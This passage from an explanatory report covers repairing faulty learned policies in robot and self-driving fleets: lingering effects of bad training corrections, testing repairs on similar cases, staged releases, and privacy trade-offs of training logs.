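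Rolling back the policy does not remove bad recordings from the training pool. If developers restore version 12 but keep the recordings from site B, the next training run may produce the same hesitation. Pathak and Krishna measured a similar effect. After eight further rounds of training without a harmful user, 15 per cent of one of that user's habits remained, because training kept reusing the old corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections, only 2 per cent remained.

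Developers then need to test the repaired policy on cases similar to the original failure. For the tray robots, these would include blue trays at site B, trays in colours that don't appear in the pool, and blue trays with a person's hand inside, where the robot should wait. A repair that removed every pause would pass the original test but create a more dangerous fault. Waymo's car-park patch and its repeated recalls over closed freeway lanes show that a fix can leave similar cases unsolved.

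### Documented practice and advice

Developers have published more about their repairs than about how they found the causes. Waymo's account of the school-bus fault, for example, gives the dates of the first detection, the diagnosis and the update. Waymo's update for police hand signals took about seven weeks to reach the whole fleet, so cars with and without it were on the road at the same time, but the dates don't show whether Waymo compared the two groups.

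The packing fleet's separate fault log and message labels are also documented practice. Wang and colleagues' published algorithm has no staged release. The ROS 2 tracing tools work on real robots, but their publication doesn't show how many fleet operators use them.

This report recommends the full swap test, the random choice of work areas and the silent trial before each update; it does not claim that these developers use them. Pathak and Krishna add that the training log should store the order of the updates and their random seeds as well as who supplied each correction. They also warn that such a log is a privacy risk because it contains the data of anyone who later asks for removal. After retraining the policy without that person's data, the operator must also delete the log and the affected copies of the policy. Engineers may then be unable to reproduce a failure from the weeks when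 that person was correcting the robot.
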